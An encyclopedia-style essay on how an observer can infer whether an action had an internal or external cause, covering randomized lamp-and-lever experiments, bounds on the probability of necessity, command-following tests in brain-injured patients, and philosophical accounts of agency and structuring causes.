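# Inferring internal causation from external behaviour

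## What is a self-caused action, and what can an observer see of it?

Inferring internal causation from external behaviour means using what a system does and what happens around it to work out whether the cause of an action lay inside or outside the system. The problem belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and evidence. It comes up wherever someone can watch a thing act but cannot see its workings. Biologists meet it when an animal sets off across a field without an obvious trigger, doctors when a patient who cannot speak moves a hand, and engineers when software does something nobody asked it to do.

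### A box, a lamp and a lever

A simple example can define most of the terms. A closed box stands on a table with a lever beside it, and from time to time an arm comes out of the box and presses the lever. A lamp in front of the box is sometimes on. An observer sits across the room with a notebook.

The system is the thing whose actions the observer wants to explain, here the box and its arm. The environment is everything else in the room, and the boundary is the line the observer draws between the two. An input is anything that crosses the boundary from the environment and can affect what the box does, such as lamplight. An output is an effect the system has on the environment, such as a press of the lever. An internal state is a condition inside the boundary that affects what the box does but that the observer cannot see, such as the charge left in a battery or a running count of flashes.

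The boundary between a system and its surroundings is not always obvious. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall Niels Bohr's example of a stick that may belong to the person wielding it or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also mention a learning program whose random-number generator can be counted as part of the program or part of its surroundings. Similarly, if the lamp and the box share a power supply and wiring, an observer could reasonably draw one boundary around both. A press that follows a flash would then have an internal cause instead of an external one, even though nothing in the room had changed. Any claim that an action was self-caused is therefore incomplete without a stated boundary.

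### Three senses of "self-caused"

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and the box can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

An action is *untriggered* if no outside event (a trigger) set it off at that particular time. For example, the box's arm might come down while the lamp is off and the room is still. To show that this press was untriggered, the observer needs a record of every outside influence that could have reached the box just before it. Noting that the lamp was off covers only one of them, and a passing lorry or a radio signal might have set off the press. An observer can rule out some possible triggers without ever showing that the list of them was complete.

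An action is *state-dependent* if it depended on the system's internal state as well as on the input. Suppose the box presses the lever on every second flash. A flash triggers each press, but whether a given flash does so also depends on a counter inside the box. The natural evidence for state-dependence is that the same input leads to different results. *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) uses this variation to define an "apparent action" for a passive observer with a memory. An apparent action occurs when the same observation is followed by different outcomes on two occasions, although the observer's memory was the same on both, which leads the observer to suspect a hidden mechanism.

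Under that definition, whether an observer sees apparent actions depends on what the observer remembers. Someone who sees only the present position of a thrown ball cannot tell where it will go next, but if they also remember its previous position, they can work out its momentum and predict its flight, so the apparent actions disappear. Likewise, the box that presses on every second flash looks perfectly regular to an observer who remembers whether the last flash brought a press. The box still contains a counter, but the counter stores only past inputs, which the observer has also tracked. Any remaining variation may come from an unrecorded influence or from chance. A Brownian particle, a speck jostled by the molecules of a fluid, also exhibits apparent actions by this definition. Evidence of state-dependence has to include some reason to think that the input was the same both times.

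An action is *self-originated* if its causes begin in the system, with no earlier outside source. This is the most demanding sense, and the box fails it because somebody built the counter and charged the battery. Evidence for self-origination would have to cover the system's whole history and identify a cause in it that had no earlier outside cause. Aristotle, in *Physics*, denied that animals meet the standard even when they seem to set themselves moving. The cause, in Hardie and Gaye's translation, "is not derived from the animal itself"; he connects it with natural changes such as growth and respiration, which go on in a resting animal without its doing anything. Each inner cause seems to have an earlier outer one, and this regress threatens every candidate for self-origination. A modern version of the question, which watching levers will not answer, concerns software. *Ethics of Designing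 Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

Philosophers of action are divided in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry reports wide agreement that agency involves initiating an action, but a long dispute about what initiating consists in. On the standard theory, an agent initiates an action when the agent's own mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it. This is a special case of state-dependence. Opponents hold that an agent can start an action for no reason and with no prior intent. Some appeal to causation by the agent that does not reduce to causation by the agent's states, and others to acts of will that have no cause. An outside observer can collect evidence about state-dependence, but it is hard to see what behaviour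 could be evidence for the opponents' kind of initiation rather than chance.

### Autonomy and responsiveness

Autonomy and responsiveness are separate scales, so a system that reacts less to its surroundings is not necessarily more autonomous. Autonomy is the degree to which a system's actions depend on its own states rather than on current outside influence. Responsiveness is the degree to which its actions would differ if the environment differed.

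A clock is high on autonomy and close to zero on responsiveness because its spring and gears drive the hands whatever goes on in the room. A doorbell is the opposite, since it rings when someone pushes the button and is otherwise silent. A stone on the ground is low on both. A foraging animal is high on both because it responds to the smell of food, but whether it turns towards the food and how far it will go also depend on how hungry it is and where it found food yesterday.

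The stone example needs a qualification, because a stone moves if someone kicks it. Responsiveness is always relative to a range of changes and a set of actions, and if the changes include kicks, the stone looks more like the doorbell. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The ball and its operator are the source of that action and of the energy behind it, even though one could describe falling down as something the wall does.

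An observer who places a system on one scale learns little about its place on the other. If the box presses more often when the lamp is on, it is responsive, but it might be built like a doorbell or like an animal. If the lamp makes no difference, the box may be running on its own clockwork or reacting to something else in the room. Internal control is also hard to detect in systems that rely mostly on their environment. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) gives the example of a bird that migrates between continents by gliding on air currents and moving a wing only at key moments. Its interventions are so small compared with the wind's effect that it is difficult to identify the bird statistically as the source of its own activity. A low autonomy score can therefore mean either that a system has little internal control or that it controls itself through small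 interventions.

### Watching, changing and opening

How much an observer can infer depends on their kind of access, and watching alone reveals the least. Suppose the observer recorded that the box pressed the lever in 80 of 100 minutes with the lamp on and in 10 of 100 minutes with it off. The lamp may have caused the extra presses, but the same figures could arise in other ways. A motor next door might run off the same switch as the lamp, and its vibration might shake the table and release the arm, even if the box is blind to light. The switch would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the action. Or the box itself might turn on the lamp shortly before most of its presses.

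The observer wants a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. For example, if the lamp had stayed off at noon, the box would not have pressed then. Nobody can observe that, because the lamp was on at noon. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, use poker as an example. The best player at the table may lose through bad luck, and calling that player the best implies that the same player would probably have won with different cards. Kagan and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, because it shows what a system did in the conditions it met but not what it could do in others.

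With more access, the observer can intervene, which means changing the environment rather than only watching it change. Here the observer rewires the lamp to a separate switch and tosses a coin each minute to decide whether it goes on. The motor keeps running but is no longer connected to the lamp, so over many tosses the minutes with and without light should be alike in every other way that matters, apart from chance differences. If the presses still come in about 80 of 100 minutes with the lamp on and 10 of 100 with it off, the light makes a difference. If they come in about 45 of 100 either way, it does not, and something like the motor produced the earlier pattern. Such an experiment is good evidence of responsiveness, but it gives an average over many minutes and does not by itself show whether the lamp caused any particular press.

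It also leaves the inside of the box hidden. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses the term "Black Box" for a system that is partly closed to direct observation. An observer who can open the lid may find the counter, move it on by one, and see whether the next flash brings a press. This intervention on the internal state provides about the best possible evidence of state-dependence. It is weaker evidence for the other two senses, because whether a press was untriggered still depends on what was happening in the room, and the counter has a history that began outside the box.

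### Autonomy relative to a choice of variables

So far the observer has been watching the lamp. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) base their definition of an agent on such choices about what to observe. On their account, an agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing state; autonomous, meaning that it can change state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features, or observables, that the observer has chosen to track. If the observer tracks a car's speed but not its pedal, the car's acceleration to 60 miles an hour counts as an internal change.

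Their main worked example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 and that learns noughts and crosses with matchboxes and beads. It has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it may have to move, and each box holds coloured beads for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads for the moves the machine made, with more for a win. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move it made, so the losing moves eventually run out of beads.

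An observer who follows a single game sees Menace, a game-playing machine, respond to its opponent's moves in ways those moves do not determine. At this level Menace is interactive and autonomous, but the observer cannot see its rules change in one game. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so it is also adaptable and counts as an agent. An observer who can also see the beads and read the operating manual finds that Menace applies one unchanging rule to changing numbers of beads. At that level it is still autonomous, but it is no longer adaptable and so is not an agent.

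Floridi and Sanders illustrate autonomy with SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. To an observer who tracks only the electrical properties, the paint seems to change of its own accord, so it counts as autonomous. An observer who also tracks the vibrations and has a model of how the paint works can see that each change follows directly from an input. Likewise, the lever-pressing box is autonomous under this definition for an observer who watches only the lever, but much less so for one who also watches the lamp.

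An obvious objection is that this makes autonomy a fact about the observer. If forgetting to look at the lamp is enough to make the box autonomous, then "autonomous" describes what is missing from the observer's records. Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on a "reference frame" that includes a boundary and a choice of causal variables. Kagan and colleagues raise this objection to that view, arguing that it makes agency a property of perspective, which can no longer serve as an objective feature of a system. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca worries instead that the three conditions are too permissive, because the tentacles of an octopus meet them.

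Some writers accept that agency depends on the observer. *Agency in Physics* (2020) counts a system as an agent when a given account neglects some of its physical links. A person can compress a gas by pushing a piston, and wind can do the same by driving air down a mountain. Calling the person a free agent leaves out whatever moved the person. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and treat agency as something that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the setting.

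Floridi and Sanders reply that their view allows many descriptions without making them all equally good, because levels of abstraction differ in how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. This seems right as far as it goes. Once the observer has fixed a boundary and a list of variables, whether the box ever presses with no change in the listed inputs is a matter of fact, and the observer can get it wrong. If the lamp drives the box, leaving it off the list is a mistake that an intervention would expose. However, with the boundary held fixed, each outside variable added to the list is another possible trigger, so a longer list can reclassify an untriggered press as triggered, but never the reverse.

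The critics also face the problem of description. Kagan and colleagues classify systems by how they process information, placing "classical on/off thermostats" in the class without memory and "Bang Bang thermostats" in the class with internal states. Engineers ordinarily use both names for the same sort of device. Many such thermostats switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two, whether the heating is on depends on which of them the room reached last, so the thermostat has a memory. An observer who reads the room temperature to the nearest five degrees will never notice it.

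## How can an observer show that an action would not have occurred without a change outside?

An observer who controls the lamp can find out whether light makes the box press more often by running an experiment, with a few decisions made in advance. It is harder to find out whether the lamp caused one particular press, because the observer would have to know what the box would have done in that same minute in the dark. Data usually narrow the answer to a range, which may be too wide to be useful.

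### Building the test

The observer first fixes a time window, say one minute after the lamp comes on, in which a press counts as a possible response. A much shorter window may close before a slow mechanism has acted, while a longer one will include more presses that would have happened anyway. If the box presses in 20% of one-minute windows in the dark, and each minute is independent of the others, it will press at least once in 67% of five-minute windows, which leaves little room for the lamp to make a visible difference. The observer also has to choose the window before seeing the data, because trying ten lengths and reporting the one with the largest difference will often produce an apparent response in a box that does not detect light.

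The next step is to measure the background rate, which is how often the box presses when the lamp is off. Without it, a count of 30 presses in 50 lit windows doesn't show that the lamp has any effect, since the box may press in 60% of dark windows too. The dark windows should be as long as the lit ones and come from the same session, because a rate measured last week may reflect a fuller battery.

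The observer then needs to randomize the order of lit and dark windows, for example by shuffling 50 cards marked "lit" with 50 marked "dark" and turning over one at the start of each window. Suppose the box presses in 30 of the 50 lit windows and 10 of the 50 dark ones. The rates are 60% and 20%, so the relative risk, the ratio of the two, is 3. With only 100 windows, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from about 1.65 to 5.5.

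The observer can use a permutation test to check whether the shuffle alone could have produced such a difference. The test assumes that the lamp made no difference in any window, so the box would have pressed in the same 40 windows whatever the order of the cards. The observer keeps the record of presses as it is, reshuffles the cards, counts how many of the 40 presses now fall in windows labelled "lit", and repeats this many thousands of times on a computer. The average count is 20. A count of 30 or more comes up about once in 24,000 shuffles, and a split at least that uneven in either direction about once in 12,000, so chance is a poor explanation of the result. For a table of two conditions and two outcomes, statisticians can calculate these probabilities exactly with Fisher's exact test.

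The permutation test does not require the windows to be independent of one another. If a box presses in bursts, many standard tests would wrongly count each burst as several separate pieces of evidence. The permutation test avoids this by leaving the bursts in place and moving only the labels. However, it relies on the original shuffle having been random.

### What randomising removes

Like a coin toss, shuffling the cards makes the lamp's timing independent of the motor next door and of the box's own activity. It also keeps the observer from influencing the timing, which matters if they tend to reach for the switch when the arm looks ready to move.

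A regular schedule would work less well than a random one. If the observer alternated lit and dark minutes, a box with a two-minute internal cycle might press in every lit minute and no dark one without sensing light. Under a random order, such a match would be very unlikely, and the permutation test accounts for that probability.

The lamp may still come with a click of the switch or a little heat, and the experiment does not separate their effects from the light's. The observer can control for the click by flipping a dummy switch in the dark windows. Someone who can see that the lamp is on may also count a tremor as a press, so it is better to score a recording that does not show the lamp. Finally, one window can affect the next, as in the box that presses on every second flash. The comparison then gives the average effect of a flash across many histories of earlier flashes.

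### Did the lamp cause this press?

Suppose that the lamp was lit in the seventeenth window and the box pressed. A relative risk of 3 describes a hundred windows, and the question now concerns one. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work with a quantity designed for such questions. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred:

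PN = P(no press if the lamp had been off | the lamp was on and the box pressed)

If there is no confounding, as in the card experiment, Tian and Pearl show that PN must lie within certain bounds. Writing p₁ for the rate of pressing with the lamp on and p₀ for the rate with it off, the bounds are:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the lower bound is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the upper bound is 1. Ignoring sampling error, the lamp was therefore necessary for at least two thirds of the presses made while it was lit, and perhaps for all of them.

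The range arises because differently wired boxes can press at the same two rates. One box might draw a number from 1 to 10 at the start of each window, then press on 1 to 6 when the lamp is on and on 1 or 2 when it is off. Of the six numbers that lead to a press with the lamp on, four would not have led to one with it off, so PN is 4/6. Another box might also press on 1 to 6 with the lamp on, but on 9 or 10 with it off, so that the lamp prevents a press on those two numbers. This box has the same two rates, but no number produces a press in both conditions, so every press with the lamp on depended on the lamp and PN is 1.

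Each window happens only once, either lit or dark, so the two boxes would produce the same kind of record however long the experiment ran. PN is therefore non-identifiable from this kind of data. It equals 2/3 only if the lamp never prevents a press, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. An observer might justify this assumption from knowledge of how such boxes work, but not from the two rates.

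| Rate with lamp on | Rate with lamp off | Lowest possible PN | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 2/3 | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 2/3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The top row shows that a background rate of zero removes the uncertainty. If the box never presses in the dark, it would not have pressed in the dark this time either. An observer who can choose which action to study should therefore pick one that rarely occurs by itself.

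When the lamp raises the rate, the lower bound on PN equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an RR above 2 before holding someone responsible for a harm. An RR above 2 puts PN above one half, which meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because PN can exceed one half even when RR is lower.

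These calculations treat the two rates as exact. If the true relative risk is 1.65, the bottom of the confidence interval, the lower bound on PN falls from 0.67 to about 0.4. With 100 windows, the observer therefore cannot be confident that the lamp was necessary for even half of the lamp-lit presses. With 200 windows of each kind and the same rates, the bottom of the interval would rise to about 2.2 and the lower bound on PN to about 0.55. More windows would reduce this statistical error further, but PN could still lie anywhere between 2/3 and 1.

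PN also measures only whether the press would have happened without the light. If a backup cause would have released the arm in the dark, PN is zero for that press even though the light caused it.

### Equal rates do not prove independence

Suppose instead that the box presses in 60% of lit windows and 60% of dark ones. The lamp may still affect whether the box presses in a given window, since the bounds allow PN to be as high as 2/3. PN would be 2/3 if the box pressed on 1 to 6 in the light and on 5 to 10 in the dark. Four of the six numbers that produce a press in the light, 1 to 4, would not produce one in the dark. The lamp also prevents a press on four other numbers, 7 to 10, so the press rate is the same in light and dark.

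At a press rate of 50%, the lamp's effects can cancel completely. A box that presses on 1 to 5 in the light and on 6 to 10 in the dark depends on the lamp for every press, yet its rate never changes. If it draws a new number for each window, lamp and presses are statistically independent, and no test on the record of lamp and presses can find the connection. If it keeps each number for twenty windows, it presses whenever the lamp is on during some stretches and whenever the lamp is off during others. A permutation test can detect this pattern if the observer counts such runs instead of comparing overall rates.

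Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in most simple devices, but partial cancellation is much more plausible, particularly in a system with different modes. For example, a lizard might move towards a heat lamp when cold and away from it when hot, and its average response over a day could be close to zero. Sampling error can also hide a difference. Thirty presses in 50 windows under each condition is compatible with a true difference of about 19 percentage points in either direction.

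### Why watching alone leaves the answer open

Tian and Pearl show that PN can be anything from 0 to 1 if the observer only watches the lamp come on and go off. The earlier record has presses in 80 of 100 lit minutes and 10 of 100 dark ones. Even this large difference doesn't determine PN, which depends on what the box would have done in those 80 minutes had the lamp been off, and the dark minutes need not resemble them. PN is 0 if the motor caused all 80 presses and 1 if the lamp caused them all.

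An experiment alone does not settle whether presses in the watched record depended on the lamp either. The experimenter did not control the lamp in that record, and the minutes when it came on may have been unusual. Combining the two kinds of data is often much more informative. Suppose that in the experiment the box presses 45% of the time whether the lamp is on or off. Then if the lamp had been off throughout the 200 watched minutes, the box would not have pressed in about 110 of them. The record already contains 90 dark minutes without a press, which leaves 20. So at most 20 of the 80 lamp-lit presses depended on the lamp, and PN is no higher than 1/4. The experiment alone would have allowed any value from 0 to 1, even for presses made during the experiment.

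Tian and Pearl's example is a lawsuit over a drug, with figures they say they contrived to make the point. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. From the trial alone, the 2 extra deaths out of 16 would suggest a 12.5% chance that the drug caused the death of a given person who took it. In a separate record of 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died without the drug, and the 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of them. Both people who took the drug and died would therefore have lived without it, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. A small sampling error in either study would make this conclusion less certain, but the example shows that a tiny average effect in a trial is compatible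 with certainty that the drug caused a particular death.

### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid objected to this way of reasoning about single cases. The reasoning treats each unit, here a window, as having two fixed outcomes, one with the cause and one without, although nobody can observe both. Dawid called this fatalism and argued that conclusions that depend on how the two outcomes are related rest on assumptions that no data could test.

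The objection is strongest when the system contains real chance. Suppose the box that presses on 1 to 6 in the light and on 1 or 2 in the dark takes its numbers from a radioactive source. If the source would have given the same number with the lamp off, PN is 2/3. If turning off the lamp would have meant a fresh draw, the box would have stayed still with probability 0.8, so PN is 0.8. It is hard to see what observation could decide between these values, or even what would make one of them correct.

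The manufacturer in Tian and Pearl's lawsuit example makes a version of the complaint when it dismisses counterfactual speculation as "purely metaphysical". Tian and Pearl's calculation partly answers this, because the combined data rule out most values of PN. A claim about what would have happened can therefore conflict with evidence, even though nobody can observe it directly. They also argue that if whatever determines a system's response stays constant between the observation and a later intervention, "it would have pressed" amounts to "it will press if we do this now", which an observer can check. They consider this constancy reasonable for physical devices, roughly reasonable for patients' genetic attributes, and less reasonable for economies under continual outside shocks, and it fails in quantum systems.

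This reply seems good enough to defend the bounds, at least for systems that behave like ordinary machinery, but it gives less support to any exact figure between them. Reporting that the lamp was necessary with probability 2/3 assumes that the lamp never prevents a press and, if the box's workings involve real chance, also assumes something about that chance. Reporting the range avoids the assumption about prevention.

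### Narrowing the range

The most direct way to narrow the bounds is to record more about the system before each window. Suppose the box hums in half the windows, and the observer notes the hum before turning over the card. In humming windows, the box presses every time with the lamp on and 40% of the time with it off. In silent windows, the rates are 20% and zero. The averages are still 60% and 20%, but the observer can now rule out that the lamp prevented any presses, because a humming box always presses with the lamp on and a silent box never presses with it off. PN is therefore exactly 2/3.

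Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, reviews results of this kind, including later work by Dawid. Dawid and Musio showed that splitting the data raises the lower bound on PN only if the suspected cause makes the outcome more likely in some groups and less likely in others, as with the lizard and the heat lamp. An observer could also detect that a box's every press depends on the lamp, even though its press rate stays at 50%, if some outward sign revealed which half of the numbers the box had drawn.

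Each group has to be large enough to provide reliable rates, which is difficult when there are many features. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no features, which can combine in 32,768 ways. Even with five million experimental and five million observational samples, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja therefore merges the combinations into a few groups that keep as much information as possible about the outcome. In simulations with 1,500 units, these groups achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing possible with the full set of features. A standard clustering method did almost as well when Deja applied it to the same predictions of the outcome, so most of the benefit comes from grouping units by how they are likely to respond.

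*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) presents a method for an observer who knows only part of how a system works. The method searches every combination of hidden responses that fits the data and the known causal facts, and finds the lowest and highest possible probabilities of causation. The observer could combine separate studies of background features, such as the hum and the temperature of the box. Data on an intermediate step could also help, such as a relay that clicks between the light coming on and the arm moving. In simulations, the extra constraints tightened earlier bounds, but the result is still generally a range.

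Adding observational data to an experiment can also help. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a related quantity, the share of all units that would have the outcome with the cause but not without it. In a simulated vaccine trial, 795 of 1,500 vaccinated people and 720 of 1,500 unvaccinated people avoid infection. From these results, the share who avoid infection only because of the vaccine could be anywhere from 5% to 52%. Adding data on 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows the range to between 33% and 41%. On Li and Pearl's assumptions, the expected gain from adding such data is greatest when both experimental rates are near one half. In another example, where the rates are 10% and 90%, the expected gain is only one percentage point.

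### Testing whether a patient follows commands

Doctors face the box problem when a patient with a severe brain injury moves a hand shortly after being asked to. The movement may be a response or a coincidental spasm. Habbal, Gosseries and colleagues, in a paper discussed below, cite earlier findings that clinicians misdiagnose about 40% of conscious patients.

The standard bedside examination, *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised* (Giacino and Kalmar, 2004), contains a simple version of the test. The examiner counts spontaneous movements for one minute and chooses a command for a movement that the patient rarely makes unprompted. The examiner gives the command four times and allows 10 seconds for each response. Three clear responses count as "reproducible" movement to command. In another part, the examiner waves while telling the patient to hold still. A patient who waves back gets credit for an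 automatic response, not for following the instruction.

With only four trials, the strength of a pass as evidence depends heavily on the background rate of movement. A patient who moved the hand at random twice a minute would have about a 28% chance of moving in any given 10-second window, and would pass the three-out-of-four rule about 7% of the time. At six random movements a minute, the patient would pass about half the time. The problem is worse for some commands, which the examiner gives every 15 seconds, so the response windows cover two thirds of the session. The test therefore relies heavily on the advice to choose a rare movement.

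In *Assessment of command-following in minimally conscious brain injured patients*, Whyte, DiPasquale and Vaccaro (1999) ran a separate experiment on each of eight people with serious brain injuries to test whether they followed commands. The patients were in a vegetative state, awake but without signs of awareness, or a minimally conscious state, with limited or inconsistent signs. For each patient, the researchers chose a behaviour and used a chi-square test or Fisher's exact test to compare how often it occurred after a command and under suitable control conditions. They also used measures from signal detection theory, which treats a movement after a command as a hit and a movement in the control condition as a false alarm, so a patient who moves constantly will have many hits but just as many false alarms.

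Whyte and colleagues report that the method could identify whether a particular behaviour was a response to command, and whether it became more reliable over time or with treatment. Such a test needs a fair number of trials. If a patient moves after three of four commands and none of four control sentences, Fisher's test gives a 1 in 14 probability of a result at least that favourable by chance alone. A positive result also doesn't show which individual movements were responses to the command. At the rates in the box, 60% after a command and 20% otherwise, up to a third of the apparent responses might have happened anyway.

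Later researchers looked for movements too small to see. Habbal, Gosseries and colleagues (2014), in *Volitional electromyographic responses in disorders of consciousness*, recorded electrical activity in the muscles of 38 patients and 18 healthy volunteers. They played three commands, "Move your hands", "Move your legs" and "Clench your teeth", and a control sentence, "It is a sunny day", four times each, in random order, 30 seconds apart. In 20 patients, the relevant muscle was more active after at least one command than after the control sentence. The team then tested whether the response was specific. For example, the leg muscle had to react more to the leg command than to the other commands, and no other muscle could show the same pattern. Only four patients passed, one of them diagnosed as being in a vegetative state.

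The drop from twenty to four comes from a change in the counterfactual. Comparing a command with the sunny-day sentence tests whether the muscle would have been quieter after ordinary speech. Comparing it with the other commands tests whether the muscle would have been quieter after a request for a different movement, which is closer to what people mean by following a command. The stricter test removes patients who tense up at any instruction, or whose spasms coincided with the command by chance. But it may also remove someone who understands the command and tenses the whole body when trying to move a leg. Failing the test is not strong evidence that a patient cannot respond, because even with the easier comparison only 11 of the 18 healthy volunteers showed a detectable response to the leg command. Brain imaging has also found responses to commands in some patients who do not visibly move.

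In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) filmed the faces of 37 patients who had arrived in a coma and tracked movements as small as a fifth of a millimetre. Each recording began with a minute of rest, followed by ten repetitions of one command at varying intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. A recording counted as positive if the software found a response in at least three of the ten trials. When the command was to open the eyes, the software detected responses in 30 of 36 patients and clinicians detected them in 25. The software detected them an average of 4.1 days earlier than clinicians did.

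That head start may partly reflect repeated testing. If random eye movements passed the software's threshold after one command in ten, a single recording would be positive about 7% of the time. The study had 246 usable recordings for the eye command, or about seven per patient. With seven recordings, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%, and an early false positive would look like early detection. The true rate of accidental responses may be much lower. Cheng and colleagues found that patients with more and larger responses had better outcomes when they left hospital. This suggests that the software was detecting real responses to commands, though recovering patients may simply move more.

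To check whether the movements matched the instructions, the team trained a classifier to identify from the facial movements which of three commands a patient had heard. It was right about eye-opening 81% of the time. But each recording contained only one command, so the classifier might have relied on differences between recordings, such as the patient's posture or alertness that day. Mixing the commands at random within each recording, as Habbal and colleagues did, would remove that explanation.

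## Can an action triggered from outside still be self-caused?

A test showing that a patient moves on command, or that a box presses when the lamp comes on, identifies an outside cause of the action but doesn't rule out an inside one. For example, a flash triggered the presses of the box that counted flashes, but those presses also depended on the box's count.

### Two causes that are each necessary

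Suppose a fox crosses a yard to a bowl only if it is hungry and the bowl contains food. Over 200 evenings, the fox is hungry on 100 and a householder fills the bowl on 100. Both happen on 50 evenings, and the fox crosses on all of those 50 and only those 50. None of these crossings would have happened if the bowl had been empty or if the fox had not been hungry, so food and hunger were each necessary for 100% of them.

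Each of the two figures is the proportion of crossings that would disappear without one factor. They can add up to 200%, as they do here, because they aren't shares of a fixed total and the same crossing can count towards both. Even if every crossing depended on the food, every crossing may also have depended on hunger.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), argued that nobody can divide the credit for a single event among causes that interact. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

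Researchers often turn instead to analysis of variance, which divides up the differences between many cases rather than the causes of one. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. Suppose the fox is hungry on 90% of winter evenings and the bowl is full on 50%, while in summer these figures swap. If hunger and food vary independently, the variation in whether the fox crosses divides up as follows:

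| Season | Hungry | Bowl full | Variation due to food | Variation due to hunger | Variation due to their combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Summer | 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% | 9% |

The fox works in the same way all year. Food seems more important in winter only because the fox's hunger hardly varies then. Removing a source of variation can even make behaviour vary more. If the fox is hungry on half of evenings and the bowl is full on half, it crosses on a quarter. If it is always hungry, it crosses on half, so its behaviour varies more from one evening to the next.

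Lewontin's alternative was the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of internal condition and environment. The fox's table has four entries. The fox crosses when it is hungry and the bowl is full, and stays put in the other three cases. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, also argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to comparing causes, even across a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples don't clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. For example, we can know that crossings vary with the bowl without knowing whether the fox responds to the smell of food or the sound of someone filling the bowl.

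Apportioning does work when effects are additive, meaning that each factor makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. Suppose a fed fish in the dark swims 20 metres a minute, hunger always adds 10, and light always adds 5. A hungry fish in the light then swims 35 metres a minute, and hunger accounts for 10 of the extra 15 and light for 5. Lewontin warned that researchers often assume additivity without evidence, and that a study covering a narrow range of environments can badly underestimate interaction. In data he took from experiments on fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, which genetic types survived better depended on the temperature.

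### Triggers and wiring

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske defined behaviour as a process in which an internal state causes a movement. This lets us recognise both an external trigger and an internal cause without deciding how much each contributed. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the definition with a rat. When the rat presses a lever, something inside it moves its paw, but if an experimenter moves the paw, the movement is not part of the rat's behaviour. If a light prompts the rat to press the lever, the press is still the rat's behaviour, because the light acts through the rat's internal state.

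Dretske also distinguished a triggering cause, which starts the process, from a structuring cause, which set up the system so that a particular internal state produces a particular movement. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

A thermostat's behaviour has both a triggering cause and a structuring cause. A fall in temperature triggers it by bending a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The structuring cause is the work of whoever connected the thermostat to the furnace. Lockery and Stich imagine a thermostat that opens a garage door. The day's heat explains why the door opened when it did, but not why heat opens the door at all. The owner may have set it up that way to cool the house, let the dog out or play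 a joke.

Like the thermostat, a dog that sits at a whistle has a trigger, an internal state and a movement, but in the dog, training connected the internal state to the movement. Sitting brought food only when the whistle had sounded, so the dog's internal response to the whistle came to cause sitting. For Dretske, this history makes sitting an action. Butlin (2022) sets out Dretske's conditions in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*: an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce an output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. The dog meets all three conditions, but the thermostat does not, because it has not learned to produce its output.

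Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying, and it does seem circular. He also finds the conditions too weak, because an image classifier that learns to label pictures of pandas would meet them. He would add the condition that an agent produces outputs because they help it do well over a series of interactions, as when a move in a game leads to a later reward.

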